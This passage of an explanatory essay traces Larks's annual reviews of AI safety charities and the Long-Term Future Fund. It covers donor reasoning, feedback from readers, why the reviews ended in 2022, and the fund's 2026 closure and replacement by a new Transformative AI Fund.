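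Larks's 2021 decision to donate to the LTFF seems somewhat inconsistent with how Larks had treated MIRI. Larks had donated to MIRI for many years and admired its work, but stopped in 2019 because MIRI disclosed too little, and also noted that its budget was already large. In 2021 Larks again ruled out some organisations because they disclosed too little for Larks to evaluate them. Larks also described the LTFF's public disclosure as weak, but donated to it because what the managers had shared privately was "adequate".

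This is consistent as a personal decision, because MIRI withheld its research from Larks as well as from everyone else, whereas Larks had seen drafts about the LTFF's recent grants. Other donors had seen neither MIRI's research nor those drafts, so the two cases looked much more alike to them. Larks said the decision was not a recommendation, and readers probably should not have taken it as one.

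### Whom the organisations would fund

For the 2021 review, Larks for the first time asked each organisation which other organisation it would be most excited to see funded, to draw on what they knew about each other's plans and abilities. The LTFF won clearly. The distant runner-up was a general sentiment that donors should fund something that seemed underfunded.

Larks called this a significant data point in the fund's favour, but gave several reasons for caution. The question may favour well-known organisations with many social connections. Some organisations declined to answer, and those on better terms with Larks were probably more willing to answer. Larks regretted not promising to share the answers only in aggregate. The review does not say how many votes the LTFF received.

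Some of the organisations may also have hoped for a grant. Larks thought this mattered little, because each could expect only a small share of any extra money the fund received. BERI, for example, got about 5% of what the LTFF granted in 2021. But the poll's rules stopped organisations from naming themselves, and 5% of a donation to the fund is still more than an organisation would get from a donation to a rival. A fund is also a convenient answer for someone who doesn't know who needs money most or doesn't want to pick a favourite among their peers. The poll is decent evidence that people in the field thought well of the LTFF's managers, but much weaker evidence of how much better the fund was than the other options.

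### Evidence that other donors used the reviews

A few readers said the reviews had affected their giving. One wrote that the 2020 review had made them more inclined to donate to the LTFF that year. Another used it to assess several organisations quickly when the donation website Every.org began matching gifts. A third called it extremely useful for choosing AI charities.

People also recommended the reviews to other donors. In the LessWrong thread *What is the most effective way to donate to AGI XRisk?*, a donor who gave to MIRI asked whether anyone could make better use of small donations. An independent researcher, who disclosed living on an LTFF grant, recommended the fund. Another person pointed to Larks' reviews, and a third endorsed both suggestions but would personally have entered a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and the winner decides where it all goes. The donor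 thanked people for the suggestions but did not report changing anything.

Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter summarising alignment research, told his readers that anyone wanting to donate in the field should read the 2020 review. He looked forward to the review every year, partly because it covered many papers his newsletter had missed.

Alex Flint admired the 2020 review but was more critical of its reasoning. Larks believed that solving interesting problems would attract more researchers, who would then solve more problems. Flint thought this was completely wrong, because growth creates noise and most people find it hard to do deep work in a noisy field. He also pointed out that Larks' conclusions depended on judging which research was valuable, which is difficult even several years later. Flint did not argue for or against the LTFF, but the fund supported newcomers, and if he was right,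 a grant that brought another person into the field could do some harm as well as good.

One of the LTFF's managers corrected the 2019 review in the comments. According to this manager, CEA had never refused the second grant to the Center for Applied Rationality, and was still deciding when a private donor stepped in. The manager also said that the fund had not endorsed the grant that forum users had criticised a second time; practical problems had delayed CEA's proper evaluation of it by a round. The manager at first implied that Larks had left out some of the fund's corrections, then apologised after realising that the managers had not sent them in time. These corrections probably explain why, in 2021, Larks remembered only one veto.

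In 2023 somebody asked Larks whether donors had benefited from the reviews or made specific decisions because of them. Some donors had told Larks they had, occasionally years later, but generally without saying how much difference the reviews had made. The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing he had done as a result. This is good evidence that people read the reviews and that a few used them to make decisions. Nobody said how much money those decisions involved, so there is no way to estimate how much the reviews directed to the LTFF or to anyone else.

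### Why Larks stopped

Larks (2022) announced in *Larks's Quick takes* on 30 August that there would be no review that year, because the reviews took a lot of time, Larks had many conflicts of interest, and Larks no longer needed to write them to stay involved in the community, which had been one of the original motives. Larks also doubted that the reviews could still help small donors much, because large funders now supplied so much of the money.

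If you give $1,000 to a large organisation that Open Philanthropy supports, Open Philanthropy may give it $1,000 less, so it hardly matters which of these organisations you choose. If the large funders have looked at an organisation and turned it down, there is a high chance that they were right. And if an organisation is so small that they have never heard of it, Larks probably hadn't either.

The argument is strong against a yearly comparison of large charities but weaker against the LTFF, which existed partly to find projects too small for others to notice. But the fund had a similar problem. In 2021 it received $2.1m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, equal to about 42% of what it granted that year. If a large donor was willing to top up the LTFF, a small gift might only have reduced the top-up.

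The argument also relied on the large funders staying large. Larks named two of them, Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was giving away some of its profits but collapsed that November.

Sempere suggested that Larks get substantial help, such as a research assistant. Larks had already advertised for one at the end of the 2021 review, to email organisations and copy information from their websites into a spreadsheet. By then, Larks was spending more time collecting scattered facts and less time analysing them. Sempere also thought the review could now do the most good by changing large funders' minds. Gooen agreed that it might be more valuable than ever, since people were making more decisions in the field, but recognised that Larks' time had become more valuable too.

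One reader who replied to *Larks's Shortform*, the LessWrong copy of the announcement, admitted to not caring about the donation question at all. This reader used the reviews to catch up on research and gave them to beginners as a reading list. Someone else, who had informally committed to taking over the reviews, asked when the next edition would be due. Larks suggested mid-December, in time for the American giving season.

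### Why nobody took over

No replacement seems to have appeared by the following summer, when Eevee asked for something like GiveWell for work on the long-term future (*Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, 2023). Eevee contrasted this with EA Funds, which made grants directly and, as Eevee put it, told donors to "just trust us".

Larks, who had done "a sort of version of this for many years", answered within two hours. The reviews had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work, and Larks had never been sure how many people they helped. The posts earned plenty of karma, the forum's measure of readers' approval, but so did posts that took far less effort, and Larks had little other feedback. A reader from Manifund, a funding platform, offered to commission reviews for 2022 and 2023, or to pay for the old ones.

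Other people in the discussion thought the field itself didn't suit an evaluator. GiveWell serves many small donors and assesses established charities whose work changes slowly, so its advice stays useful for several years. Most money for long-term causes came from a few large funders with their own staff. The organisations working on these causes were often new and changed quickly, and the best ones would probably get funded anyway. People good enough to evaluate them tended to prefer making grants or doing the work directly.

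A lack of candour was another problem. One commenter observed that people in the field were mostly friendly with one another, and thought the field lacked frank evaluation. The 2021 review, crediting a forum user called Linch, had made the related point that it was difficult to evaluate Open Philanthropy independently, because almost anyone capable of doing so had taken its money or might want to.

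There was still some demand for an evaluator. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one reader gave the lack of one as a reason for not having moved any donations to long-term causes. A guest manager of the LTFF would have loved to fund such a project if it was well executed, but an evaluator funded by the LTFF would have had an obvious conflict of interest in assessing the fund.

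### The end of the fund

The LTFF outlasted the reviews by four years. On 11 August 2026 its managers announced they were stepping back and closing it. By then, according to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35m. Less than a quarter of that money was granted in the years Larks assessed.

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund at the end, explained the closure in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Few others funded AI safety in 2017, but several funders now made many grants. The managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable to them than making grants directly. Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform for several funders to jointly support early projects.

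Parikh, the fund's lead, also described friction with CEA. Most grants caused no difficulty, but some of those that excited Parikh most were legally complicated or might have damaged CEA's reputation. These included some grants to individuals, which Larks had considered the fund's best feature. Over time Parikh came to consider only grants that CEA could easily handle. Larks had regretted the weakening of CEA's veto, but by Parikh's account CEA still influenced which grants the fund pursued.

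Parikh decided against handing the fund's name to a new team because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and their successors had not yet earned its reputation. Larks' favourable verdicts were also largely about those people, so donors can learn very little from them about the new fund.

About $2.8m of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and other long-term projects, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The LTFF's managers kept the final say over how it was spent. Lightcone agreed to waive its 5% fee on this money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A commenter replied that the choice of recipients posed a more important conflict of interest, since in such a small field many of them would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

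The other $0.9m or so, which EA Funds rounds up to $1m, was seed money for its new Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. In the two announcements, EA Funds and Parikh disagree somewhat about whether full-time grantmakers are a good idea. EA Funds hopes to repeat the success of its Animal Welfare Fund, which it attributes mainly to a full-time leader and a strong team. Parikh accepted that dedicated staff are better at handling many small applications, but thought that people who make grants all day rarely develop deep views about the work they fund. For that reason, the LTFF had mostly relied on people who spent the rest of their time running organisations or doing research.

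The new fund's plans address several of Larks' old complaints. The fund focuses on AI, and supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they overlap with AI. It expects most grants to be below $150,000, and intends to leave established organisations to larger funders. It has promised quarterly reports that explain representative grants, with the first due before the end of 2026. It will still leave some recipients out of its public database when their work requires privacy, but will include their grants in the reports' totals.

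Giving What We Can, which recommends charities and funds to donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 and decided to rely on it, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds* page. It has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund, so it lists the fund as an option for donors without recommending it.
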